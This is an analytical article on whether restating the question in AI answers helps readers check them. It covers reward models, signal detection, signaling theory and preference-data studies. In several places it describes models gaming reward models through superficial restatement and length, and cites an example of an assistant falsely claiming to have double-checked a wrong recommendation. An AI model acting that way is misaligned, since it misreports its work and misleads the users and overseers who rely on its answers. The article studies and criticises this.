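# Restating the question in AI answers: does it help people check them, or only look diligent?

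## Restatement in answers, and what it means to check one

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often repeat part of the user's question in their answers. An answer may open with a paraphrase of the request, repeat the user's figures and conditions, and close with a summary of a point from two paragraphs earlier. Restatement is any part of an answer that repeats what the question or the answer has already said. It can make an answer look careful. A reader who sees all her conditions repeated may well conclude that the model took account of them, but the repetition doesn't show that it did.

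Researchers who measure wordiness mostly treat restatement as padding. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) list it with stock caveats and openers such as "Great question!" as text that a simple request does not need. They gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a short answer, and found that the typical excess length differed about tenfold between models. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), an analysis of older models, sorted wordy answers into five types. "Repeating question" was the main type for Google's Gemini-1.5-flash on the exam-style test MMLU, at 67.86%, but the category also included unrelated information, so the share that only repeated the question may be lower.

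Companies train these models using raters, people who score or compare answers. Developers also train a second model, called a reward model, on the raters' choices so that it can score answers in bulk. The worry is that if raters prefer answers that restate the question, or reward models score them higher, training will produce more of them, whether or not restating makes answers easier to check.

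Developers do not seem to want answers to restate the question. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reproduces the instructions for its final evaluations, in which helpful answers avoid "repeating information from the question". *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses an audit prompt that lists "restating the question" as a form of unnecessary verbosity. These instructions show what developers asked for, but a rater with many answers to get through may still pick one that restates the question because it sounds attentive.

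In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for superficial habits that one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, might be rewarding. One of the six they identified was "contextual mirroring", which means restating the user's details so as to seem thorough, without necessarily adding anything. In their example, a user explains that a system used to reach 68% accuracy, should now reach about 70%, and varies by about 2 percentage points from run to run. The plain answer is that the user should expect around 70%. The mirrored answer first mentions the old 68% and the expected improvement, then gives the same 70%. Neither answer mentions the variation between runs, which is arguably the detail the user most needed.

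### One sum, four ways

A train ticket costs £18. A railcard takes a third off every ticket. What do four tickets cost? Each ticket comes down to £12, so the answer is £48. A plausible mistake is to discount one ticket and charge full price for the other three, which gives £66. (The word "every" matters. With a railcard that covered only its holder, £66 would be right.)

| Form | Right answer | Wrong answer |
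|---|---|---|
| Bare | £48. | £66. |
| Question restated | For four £18 tickets, with a railcard that takes a third off every ticket, you will pay £48. | For four £18 tickets, with a railcard that takes a third off every ticket, you will pay £66. |
| Result repeated | The total is £48. So you will pay £48 in all. | The total is £66. So you will pay £66 in all. |
| Steps shown | A third off the £18 fare you gave is £6, so each ticket costs £12. Four at £12 come to £48. | A third off the £18 fare you gave is £6, so one ticket costs £12. The other three at £18 come to £54. Together that is £66. |

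Restatement covers both question restatement and redundancy. Question restatement means repeating or paraphrasing the user's question, figures or conditions in the answer. Redundancy means making a point of the answer more than once, as in "So you will pay £48 in all". Explicit reference, by contrast, means linking a claim to its basis, which may be a fact in the question, a quotation or a cited source. The stepwise answers do this with "the £18 fare you gave", which ties the £12 to a figure the reader can look up.

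In the bare, restated and repeated forms, the right and wrong answers in the two columns differ only by a number. Only the stepwise form shows where the calculation went wrong, because a reader can see the other three tickets priced at £18 and question it. I think the restated wrong answer is the most misleading, because it contains the condition that the calculation ignored. "Every ticket" appears in the same sentence as a total that discounts one ticket, and nothing in the sentence connects them.

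Word counts cannot distinguish these cases. Borisov and colleagues score an answer by how many characters it has beyond the shortest sufficient reply, which is fair for their purpose. By that measure, the £48 answer that restates the question and the one that shows its steps both have excess text, but only the steps give the reader something to inspect.

### Checkable, and looking checkable

An answer is checkable for a given reader, in a given amount of time, if that reader can tell when it is wrong. An adult with half a minute can work out the fare herself, so even the bare £66 is checkable for her. A child who hasn't learned fractions gets little from the steps. A clerk with three hundred fare claims to approve before lunch can scan a line of working but can't redo every sum, so whether he catches the mistake depends on the form of the answer.

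Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also define checkability relative to a particular checker, using two conditions. Completeness requires that the model's solutions are right and that the checker accepts them. Soundness requires that the checker rejects every wrong solution, including those a model of the same kind produces to fool it. No person or model meets either condition perfectly, so they look for a high acceptance rate for right solutions and a low one for wrong solutions. The column for wrong answers in the ticket table matters so much because testing soundness means putting errors into a form of answer and seeing who catches them.

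Whether an answer is correct is separate from whether a reader can check it. The bare £48 is correct but gives the reader nothing to inspect, while the steps shown for £66 make it easy to see that the answer is wrong. Kim and Lee (2026) build on this separation in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, where one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer.

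Repeated conditions, numbered steps, citations and statements that the model has verified the result all make an answer look checkable, whether or not a check would expose an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, written for an experiment on AI checkers. A user wants a good French restaurant in Nashville that fits a budget. The assistant recommends one that is too expensive, and adds that it re-examined the budget evidence and confirmed that the restaurant qualifies. Chen and colleagues call such an account "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". In the ticket example, the equivalent would be "I applied the discount to every ticket and double-checked the total: £66", which sounds more careful than the step-by-step answer of £66 but hides the mistake.

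### How a rater's choice becomes a reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes each record in preference data as a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the answer the rater chose. In OpenAI's 2022 work, raters ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and each ranking produced a comparison for every pair of answers, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine.

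Developers then fit a reward model to the choices. The usual recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))}}$$

$x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

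Suppose raters see many pairs of right answers, one bare and one with the question restated, and pick the restated answer 62 times in 100. The scores that best fit these choices differ by $\ln(62/38)$, or about 0.49, in favour of restating. The labels do not record why raters chose as they did, so the difference is 0.49 whether restating helped them check the answer or only sounded polite. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that is correlated with raters' choices even if it did not cause them. They also note that the data can measure a preference only where the two answers differ, so a dataset in which both answers always restate the question contains no information about whether raters like it.

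The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. If restating the question adds 0.49 to the score of any answer, the language model can score higher without getting more sums right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, mention that developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to filter data. A bias toward restatement would affect both uses.

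Models are now trained on more than human preferences. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can test the result. A program that compared only the final figure would give all four versions of the £48 answer the same reward. Lambert says preference training is largely about style, and restatement is a matter of style.

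### Measuring a checker

Suppose a checker sees a mixture of right and wrong answers and marks each one "right" or "wrong". Correct acceptance, $H$, is the share of right answers that the checker accepts. False acceptance, $F$, is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the detection of faint signals, combines them into two measures:

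$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") is discrimination, or how well the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure $c$ is acceptance bias, or the checker's readiness to say "right" whatever the answer. *Flowers in the Attic*, an experiment on spotting faces and flowers in visual noise, uses the same formulas. A $d'$ of 0 means chance performance, and a $c$ of 0 means no bias. A negative $c$ means a leaning towards "yes, it's there" in that experiment, and towards "yes, it's right" when someone is checking answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

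A hypothetical example shows why both measures are necessary. Readers check 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each of three forms.

| Form of answer | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Question restated | 0.83 | 0.46 | 1.05 | −0.43 |
| Steps shown | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.07 | 0.00 |

When the question is restated, readers accept 13 more of the right answers but also 16 more of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has not changed; they are just more willing to accept any answer. Testing only right answers would therefore make restatement look helpful. When the steps are shown, acceptance of right answers ($H$) rises by about as much, but acceptance of wrong ones ($F$) falls by half, as we would expect if readers were checking better.

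Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are right and that readers behave as in the table. They judge 700 bare answers correctly and 801 restated ones, a gain of ten percentage points, but the number of wrong answers they accept rises from 30 to 46. The gain comes entirely from readers accepting more answers from a model that is usually right.

Leniency can be sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for an ideal checker, whose threshold for rejecting an answer depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, and nine answers in ten are right, the checker should reject an answer only when the evidence favors an error by more than nine to one. Leniency should therefore depend on the model's record and the stakes. If restatement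 is equally common in right and wrong answers, it gives the reader no reason to be more lenient.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling which were correct. This makes the worry about restatement plausible but doesn't settle it, because the result is about length.

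The shift can also go the other way. Chen and colleagues gave five AI checkers the same recommendations with more or less elaborate accounts of how the assistant had reached them. The checkers caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, with the evidence of each error always in view. But the most susceptible checker went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96% as the accounts grew more detailed, which means that its $H$ fell from 0.42 to 0.04. Two of the five, both from Anthropic, barely moved. (Chen and colleagues count a caught error as the hit, so their $c$ has the opposite sign.)

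Preference data records which of two answers somebody chose, but not $H$ or $F$. Those come from a checking experiment, which doesn't show which form of answer a rater would have rewarded. We therefore need separate evidence on whether raters and reward models reward restatement and whether restatement helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one.

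## When rewarding restatement also rewards correctness

Rewarding restatement could make a model more accurate even if it does nothing for the reader. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters or reward models give a higher score to an answer that restates.
2. Among the answers a model already gives to a question, the ones that restate are right more often than the ones that don't.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common.
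4. Training only chooses among the answers the model already gives. It doesn't attach restatements to answers that would otherwise lack them.

If all four assumptions hold, training produces more correct answers as well as more restatement. Whether raters and reward models prefer restatement can be measured, and training raises scores almost by definition. The doubtful assumptions are that restating the question is linked to being correct, and that this link survives once a model is rewarded for restating.

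### When a sign goes with quality

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) offers a theory of when an outward sign reveals hidden quality. It considers an employer who can see an applicant's education but not her productivity. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, whatever their education. An amount $y$ of education costs the less productive worker $y$ and the more productive worker $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker nets $2 - y^*$ with the education and 1 without it, so she gets no education if $y^*$ is above 1. The more productive worker nets $2 - y^*/2$ with it, so she gets educated if $y^*$ is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups completely, which confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive.

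If education instead costs both workers $y/2$, then with a threshold of 1.5, each nets 1.25 with education and 1 without it. Both get educated, so the employer learns nothing from their education. This is why Spence requires a signal's costs to be "negatively correlated with productive capability" if employers are to use it to tell applicants apart.

The sign doesn't have to be costly for honest senders. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that an honest signal can be free or even profitable for its sender. Many biologists used to think it had to be costly, with the peacock's train as the standard example. An earlier experiment with 196 students in Budapest also supports the newer view. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, varied both the price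 high-quality senders paid for a strong signal and the extra cost of switching to it for each type of sender. The difference in switching costs affected reliability much more than the price did. When switching costs differed, a strong signal cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality senders an extra 200, for a prize of 1,200, so low-quality senders who bluffed lost money even if they won the prize.

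Copying the question into an AI answer takes the same few words whether the answer is right or wrong. In the ticket example, the wrong answer of £66 can repeat "a third off every ticket" as easily as the right answer of £48, and either can state its total twice. Showing the steps puts reward at risk only for the wrong answer, because the working behind £66 must contain either a visible mistake or a gap.

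A paraphrase exposes some errors but not others. If the model has misread the railcard as covering one ticket and writes "with a third off one ticket", the paraphrase shows the mistake. If it has read the condition correctly but then failed to apply it, the paraphrase doesn't reveal the error. A pointer such as "the £18 fare you gave" exposes a miscopied fare but not a misapplied discount. Any error shown in these ways, including a bad step, counts against an answer only if somebody looks.

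Answers that repeat the question may still be right more often before anyone rewards the repetition, perhaps because answers that work through a problem at length tend both to repeat the question and to get it right. This correlation can last while repetition goes unrewarded, but Spence's condition concerns what happens once it is rewarded. The model doesn't have to intend to signal. Spence remarks that a person acquiring an education need not think of himself as signaling, and in a language model the training process takes the place of the applicant's choice.

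### What training does to a feature

Take a single question, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before training. A standard idealization of training with a reward $r$ gives the new probability as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior. A small $\beta$ means strong pressure toward high scores, so it is convenient to write $t = 1/\beta$ for the pressure. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that has some feature and 0 for an answer that lacks it. The feature's frequency under pressure $t$ is then

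$$\bar g(t) = \frac{E_0[g\, e^{tr}]}{E_0[e^{tr}]}$$

where $E_0$ is an average over the model's original answers. Differentiating at $t = 0$ gives

$$\bar g'(0) = E_0[g\,r] - E_0[g]\,E_0[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_0(g, r)$$

A feature starts to become more common if the original answers that have it tend to score higher, whatever the reason. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this result for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. (Their $\beta$ is the $1/\beta$ used here.) They also tested the predicted direction of change on questions that came with a wrong suggestion from the user. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several fresh answers then made agreement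 more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the covariance predicts.

Now let $C$ be 1 for a right answer and $R$ be 1 for one that restates, and suppose the reward is $r = aC + bR$. The initial growth rates are

$$\text{right answers: } a\,\mathrm{Var}(C) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,R)$$

$$\text{restating answers: } b\,\mathrm{Var}(R) + a\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,R)$$

Suppose the model's answers to a question divide up like this:

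| | Restates | Does not restate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Restating answers are right 75% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Correctness and restatement each have a variance of 0.24, and their covariance is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.06. If being right earns a reward of $a$ and restating earns $b$, the share of right answers grows at $0.24a + 0.06b$ and the share of restating answers at $0.06a + 0.24b$. A point of reward for restating therefore raises correctness, but at first only a quarter as fast as a point for being right. If a developer rewarded correctness alone, restatement would still climb from 40% toward 50%, so more restatement after training doesn't prove that anybody rewarded it.

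For rewarding restatement to improve correctness, the two must covary among answers to the same question, and the table above doesn't show whether they do. Suppose users ask two questions equally often. The model gets the easy one right 90% of the time and restates it 60% of the time. It gets the hard one right 30% of the time and restates it 20% of the time. Within each question, the covariance between restating and being right is zero. Pooling the answers produces exactly the table above, with restating answers right 75% of the time, but rewarding restatement would leave correctness at 60%. A researcher who found the 75% by pooling different questions would have no grounds for expecting an improvement.

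### Choosing answers, or adding to them

Suppose the 75% does hold for each question, and that the reward is for restatement alone. If training can only choose among existing answers, it multiplies the weight of every restating answer by $w = e^{b/\beta}$, and the share of right answers becomes

$$\frac{0.30w + 0.30}{0.40w + 0.60}$$

| $b/\beta$ | Restating | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
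| 1 | 64% | 66% |
| 3 | 93% | 73% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

Correctness rises toward a limit of 75%. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers from an unchanged model fits this description exactly. With four answers, at least one restates the question 87% of the time, and the answer picked is correct 72% of the time.

Now let the model learn to add a restatement to any answer. The 30% that were right without restating acquire one, and so do the 30% that were wrong. Every answer restates, 60% are right, and restatement no longer says anything about which. If the model adds restatements to only half of its plain answers, restating answers include 45 right for every 25 wrong, and choosing among them can lift correctness to 64% at most. (This assumes that the addition leaves the answer itself alone. That is certain for a closing summary. A model writes from left to right, so an opening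 restatement might affect what follows, for better or worse.)

Some evidence suggests that real training is closer to choosing among answers the model can already produce. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the share of problems that the model Qwen3-14B solved on its first try by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 tries the original model solved more distinct problems than the trained one. Training had concentrated on answers that were already available. Researchers disagree about how far this goes. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) contrasts this "sharpening" view with a "discovery" view, in which training finds new patterns of reasoning.

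That dispute is about hard problems, though, and a model can easily put the question in front of a wrong answer. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making a rare but reachable behavior common from producing one that needs search or new information, and restating is clearly a reachable behavior. Training also adjusts one set of weights for all questions, so a habit rewarded on one question can spread to others where it isn't linked to correctness. Training therefore seems more likely to just add copied questions to answers, including wrong ones. When researchers rewarded surface features of legal answers in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the score for those features rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

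Job applications are an unusually close real-world case, because a tailored cover letter largely repeats the job post back to the employer. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) scored letters on the platform Freelancer.com by how many distinctive words they shared with the post. At first, employers acted as if this overlap was informative. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher had a 17% better chance of winning the job. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote a tailored letter at one click. Using it raised the overlap by 1.31 standard deviations, and the correlation between overlap and callbacks fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it.

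Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked at whether tailoring had been a sign of ability. Before language models spread, more tailored proposals on the same platform predicted that the worker would complete the job, but afterwards they did not. Using a simulated market, they estimated that without this signal employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool arrived.

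The employers adapted by relying more on workers' reputation scores when deciding whom to call back, and those with recent hiring experience discounted tailored letters the most. A reward model won't adapt unless its developers collect new comparisons and retrain it. Until then, it will keep giving restatement the same reward $b$, even after restatement no longer indicates correctness.

Rewarding a signal doesn't always make it less informative. In the theoretical model in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), higher stakes or easier faking make an action reveal more about people's skill at gaming and less about what they would naturally do. But *Stakes and Signals* found that higher stakes made test scores better predictors of college performance in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or for admission to top universities.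 This happened even though higher stakes also widened the gap between richer and poorer students, which is consistent with test preparation. Skill at gaming the test may have been correlated with something that mattered later. It's hard to see what the equivalent would be for copying out a question, which takes no skill.

### Which Goodhart's law?

People usually call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and the two halves of the example fall under different ones.

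Choosing answers that restate the question is a case of regressional Goodhart. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects its errors, so correctness stops at 75%. This does no harm, since every step still improves on 60%. Adding restatements to answers leaves correctness at 60%, because it changes the measure instead of selecting on it. This is causal Goodhart, in the form Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes test scores, which raises the marks without anyone learning anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the causal label for a similar worry about length. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

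Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a measure pushes answers into a region where its old relationship with quality no longer holds. An answer that repeats every condition three times may be unlike anything in the original 40%. The covariance can't be used to predict this, because it describes only the start of training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each, and the better of them gets the higher reward. The third, at 2%, is worse than both but gets the highest reward, because part of the reward is spurious. Reward and quality are positively correlated at first, but strong optimization still shifts probability to the worst answer.

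How bad this gets depends on how far the measure can differ from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the harm is slight. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A fixed bonus for restating the question can't cause this negative correlation, but a score that rises with each repetition might.

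Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The restatement example doesn't assume that the model has such goals.

### Raters who check

In the cases so far, no rater has checked an answer. A rater who checks will mark down a wrong answer even if it restates the question. If enough raters check, a preference for restatement may hardly matter, but how many is enough?

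Suppose a rater gives $b$ points for restatement, checks a share $q$ of answers, and deducts $k$ points from any answer she rejects after a check. With correct acceptance $H$ and false acceptance $F$, a right answer loses $qk(1-H)$ on average and a wrong one $qk(1-F)$. The advantage of being right is the difference, $qk(H-F)$, and this takes the place of $a$ in the formula. If restating doesn't affect $H$ or $F$, right answers initially grow at

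$$qk(H-F)\,\mathrm{Var}(C) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,R)$$

When the model can add a restatement to any answer, the covariance goes to zero and only the first term is left. That term is zero if raters never check the answers, or if they check but can't tell right from wrong.

For an invented example, take $b = 0.49$ and the bare-answer rates $H = 0.70$ and $F = 0.30$ from the earlier hypothetical examples. Let $k = 5$, a deduction large enough that an answer receiving it would lose to an otherwise equal answer about 149 times in 150. With the variances above and no covariance, correctness grows at $0.48q$ and restatement at about 0.12. Raters would have to check about a quarter of answers for correctness to grow as fast as restatement.

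Checking at that rate rewards right answers, but it doesn't make restatement a sign of one. For that, restating has to benefit right answers more than wrong ones. Let $H_0$ and $F_0$ be the acceptance rates for plain answers and $H_1$ and $F_1$ the rates for answers that restate. Adding the restatement changes the average score by

$$\text{right answer: } b + qk(H_1 - H_0)$$

$$\text{wrong answer: } b - qk(F_0 - F_1)$$

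A right answer gains more from restatement than a wrong one only if $H_1 - F_1$ is larger than $H_0 - F_0$, which means the added text must help the checker tell right from wrong. A wrong answer does better without restatement only if $qk(F_0 - F_1)$ exceeds $b$. This is Spence's condition again, with the risk of exposure as the penalty.

In the earlier hypothetical figures, showing the steps cut $F$ from 0.30 to 0.15. If raters like the look of steps as much as they like restatement, a wrong answer gains $0.49 - 0.75q$ by including them, so it does better without them once raters check more than about 65% of answers. Below that rate, steps still help a wrong answer, though less than they help a right one. Harsher deductions can make up for rarer checks because only the product $qk$ matters, so doubling $k$ halves the rate of checking needed. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and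 the evolution of honest signaling* reaches a similar result in a simple model where receivers punish anyone who deceives them. Deception persists unless the punishment is harsh enough to keep signals reliable.

Restating the question raised $F$ by 0.16 in those figures but $H$ by 0.13. A right answer would then gain $0.49 + 0.65q$ by restating and a wrong one $0.49 + 0.80q$, so the wrong answer's advantage would grow with more checking. Even if restating had no effect on checkers, a wrong answer would still gain 0.49 from it, however often answers were checked.

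## What human raters reward: preference data and annotation studies

The reward of 0.49 for restating the question was made up. Preference data could provide a real figure, or show that no such reward exists, but only if someone separates the effect of restatement from the other differences between two answers. Researchers have mostly studied broader questions, such as which qualities are associated with an answer being preferred, how raters read, and how firmly they hold their choices.

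### Seven datasets and 160 features

Movva and colleagues identified how paired answers tend to differ and then checked which differences predict the answer raters prefer, rather than starting with a list of qualities to test.

The researchers first convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. It has 32 features and uses about four for any one pair. GPT-5 writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. A smaller model then uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate with its actual values.

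The last step is a regression on raters' choices:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The constant $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the model to the data. A positive $\beta$ means answers with more of the feature win more often than their length would predict. Movva and colleagues report this effect as a percentage-point change in win rate.

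They applied the method to seven datasets. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two models at once and vote for the better answer. Others include HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and PRISM, in which people discussed contentious topics with many different models. These are the features that come closest to restatement, with Markdown formatting for comparison:

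| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Leaves out pleasantries and commentary on the answer itself | +5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Is terse | +5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Is brief, with no extra explanation | −1 |
| Chatbot Arena | Sticks to the task, without commentary, reframing or small talk | −6 |
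| HH-RLHF | Ends with a generic question such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
| HH-RLHF | Is wordy and detailed | +2 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 |
| Reddit | Gives concise advice without elaboration | +31 |
| Reddit | Gives a long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 |
| Tulu 3 | Is short and minimal | −34 |

Across the seven datasets, 160 features passed the description test, and none of their descriptions mentions repeating the user's question or closing with a summary.

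The Arena features closest to restating the question have opposite effects. A restated question might count as commentary, which seems to lose votes, or as reframing, which seems to gain them. Either effect could also be due to chance, since only 7 of the 22 Arena features have a statistically significant effect after Movva and colleagues correct for testing so many. Ten of the 22 shift the win rate by five points or more, so at least three of those ten are not significant. The Reddit results look just as contradictory, with large gains for both concise advice and long explanations. Each probably wins against some third kind of answer, such as a joke or a dismissive reply.

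This method probably would not have detected a strong preference among raters for or against restatement. The autoencoder receives only the answers, so it cannot detect that a phrase in an answer came from the user's question. Embeddings also mainly capture what a text is about, which a paraphrase of the question does little to change. Movva and colleagues tried adding the question to a simpler model of raters' choices, but this brought no consistent improvement. They suggest that answers often reveal the question, as when one begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". Restatement may therefore be part of the reason they could leave the question out.

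Controlling for length causes another problem. In the ticket example, the bare answer is one word long and the restated one is 18. If a rater prefers the longer answer, the regression attributes most of that preference to the 17 extra words, and $\beta$ for restatement measures only whether raters prefer restating to 17 words of something else. This is a sensible way to isolate a feature, but a language model is trained on the whole reward, including the part for length, so training would still encourage restatement even if $\beta$ were zero.

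The choice of questions matters even more. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, though they kept doubtful cases. They would have removed the train ticket question. The remaining questions are mostly requests for advice, opinion and creative writing, where "checking the answer" often has no clear meaning. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether raters prefer a sum when the answer restates the question, or whether they prefer a wrong sum with a restatement to a right one without it.

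The features capture 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. They therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn about raters' choices in HH-RLHF.

An average can also hide disagreement among raters. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which the same people rated many conversations, using paragraphs instead of lists lowers the win rate by 48 points, the largest stylistic effect in the seven tables. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of those raters prefer paragraphs. Similarly, some people may like seeing their question restated while others find it tiresome, and the average could then be near zero, just as it would be if nobody cared.

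Movva and colleagues' second technique would suit restatement better. To compare preferences across datasets, they picked a feature, had a model judge which answer in each pair showed more of it, and reran the regression on 10,000 pairs per dataset. Jokes, for example, made answers more likely to be preferred in Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. They picked only from features they had already found, which did not include restatement, but the technique would also work with features chosen in other ways.

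### Repetition when researchers look for it

In an earlier study, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) named 29 properties in advance, including repetition. They took about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, rate both answers on each property. They then used a regression to estimate each property's "degree of preference", the probability that an answer wins if it is better on that property and equal on the rest, with 50% meaning indifference.

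One property was "non-repetitive", on which GPT-4-Turbo marked an answer down for giving the same or similar information several times. Human checkers agreed with 96 of the 100 ratings they checked for this property. Li and colleagues split the votes into 16 overlapping groups by type of request and listed the three most and three least preferred properties in each group. "Non-repetitive" was not on any of these lists.

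"Lengthy", however, is among people's top three for advice, conversation, general knowledge and code, so its weight in those four groups must be larger than the weight on avoiding repetition. Under the fitted model, an answer that became much longer only by repeating itself would therefore gain more votes for its length than it lost for the repetition. The model counts a difference in length only when the shorter answer has less than 70% of the longer one's words. This also assumes that the repetition doesn't make the answer less clear, which the model treats as a separate property. This is the closest these studies come to evidence that people reward redundancy, and the reward comes through length.

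The finding on repetition doesn't extend to question restatement. GPT-4-Turbo rated repetition without seeing the user's question, so it could only detect repetition within the answer.

Another property, "clarify intent", applied to 459 requests whose meaning was unclear, and it was among people's three favorite properties for those requests. An answer could earn a high rating by making a reasonable guess at what the user meant, adding relevant information or asking for more. Saying "I take you to mean the Saturday service" might qualify, but so would a follow-up question that restated nothing.

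Li and colleagues print one pair of answers in full, and the losing answer restates the request. The user wants a plan for a Saturday in Paris, from noon to 10pm, with no museums or other slow activities and preferably with vegan meals. The losing answer opens by repeating the date and promising lunch, dinner and short activities. It then schedules a museum visit and two dinners, and describes ordinary restaurants as vegan bakeries. The winning answer is 102 words long, compared with 346 for the loser, and goes straight to a list of times, although it also recommends a restaurant that isn't known to be vegan. The user may have objected to the museum, the other mistakes or the length, so this one vote can't show how much the opening sentence helped or hurt.

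Across all the votes, people were surprisingly tolerant of mistakes. These are the average degrees of preference for the answer with fewer errors:

| Errors | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |

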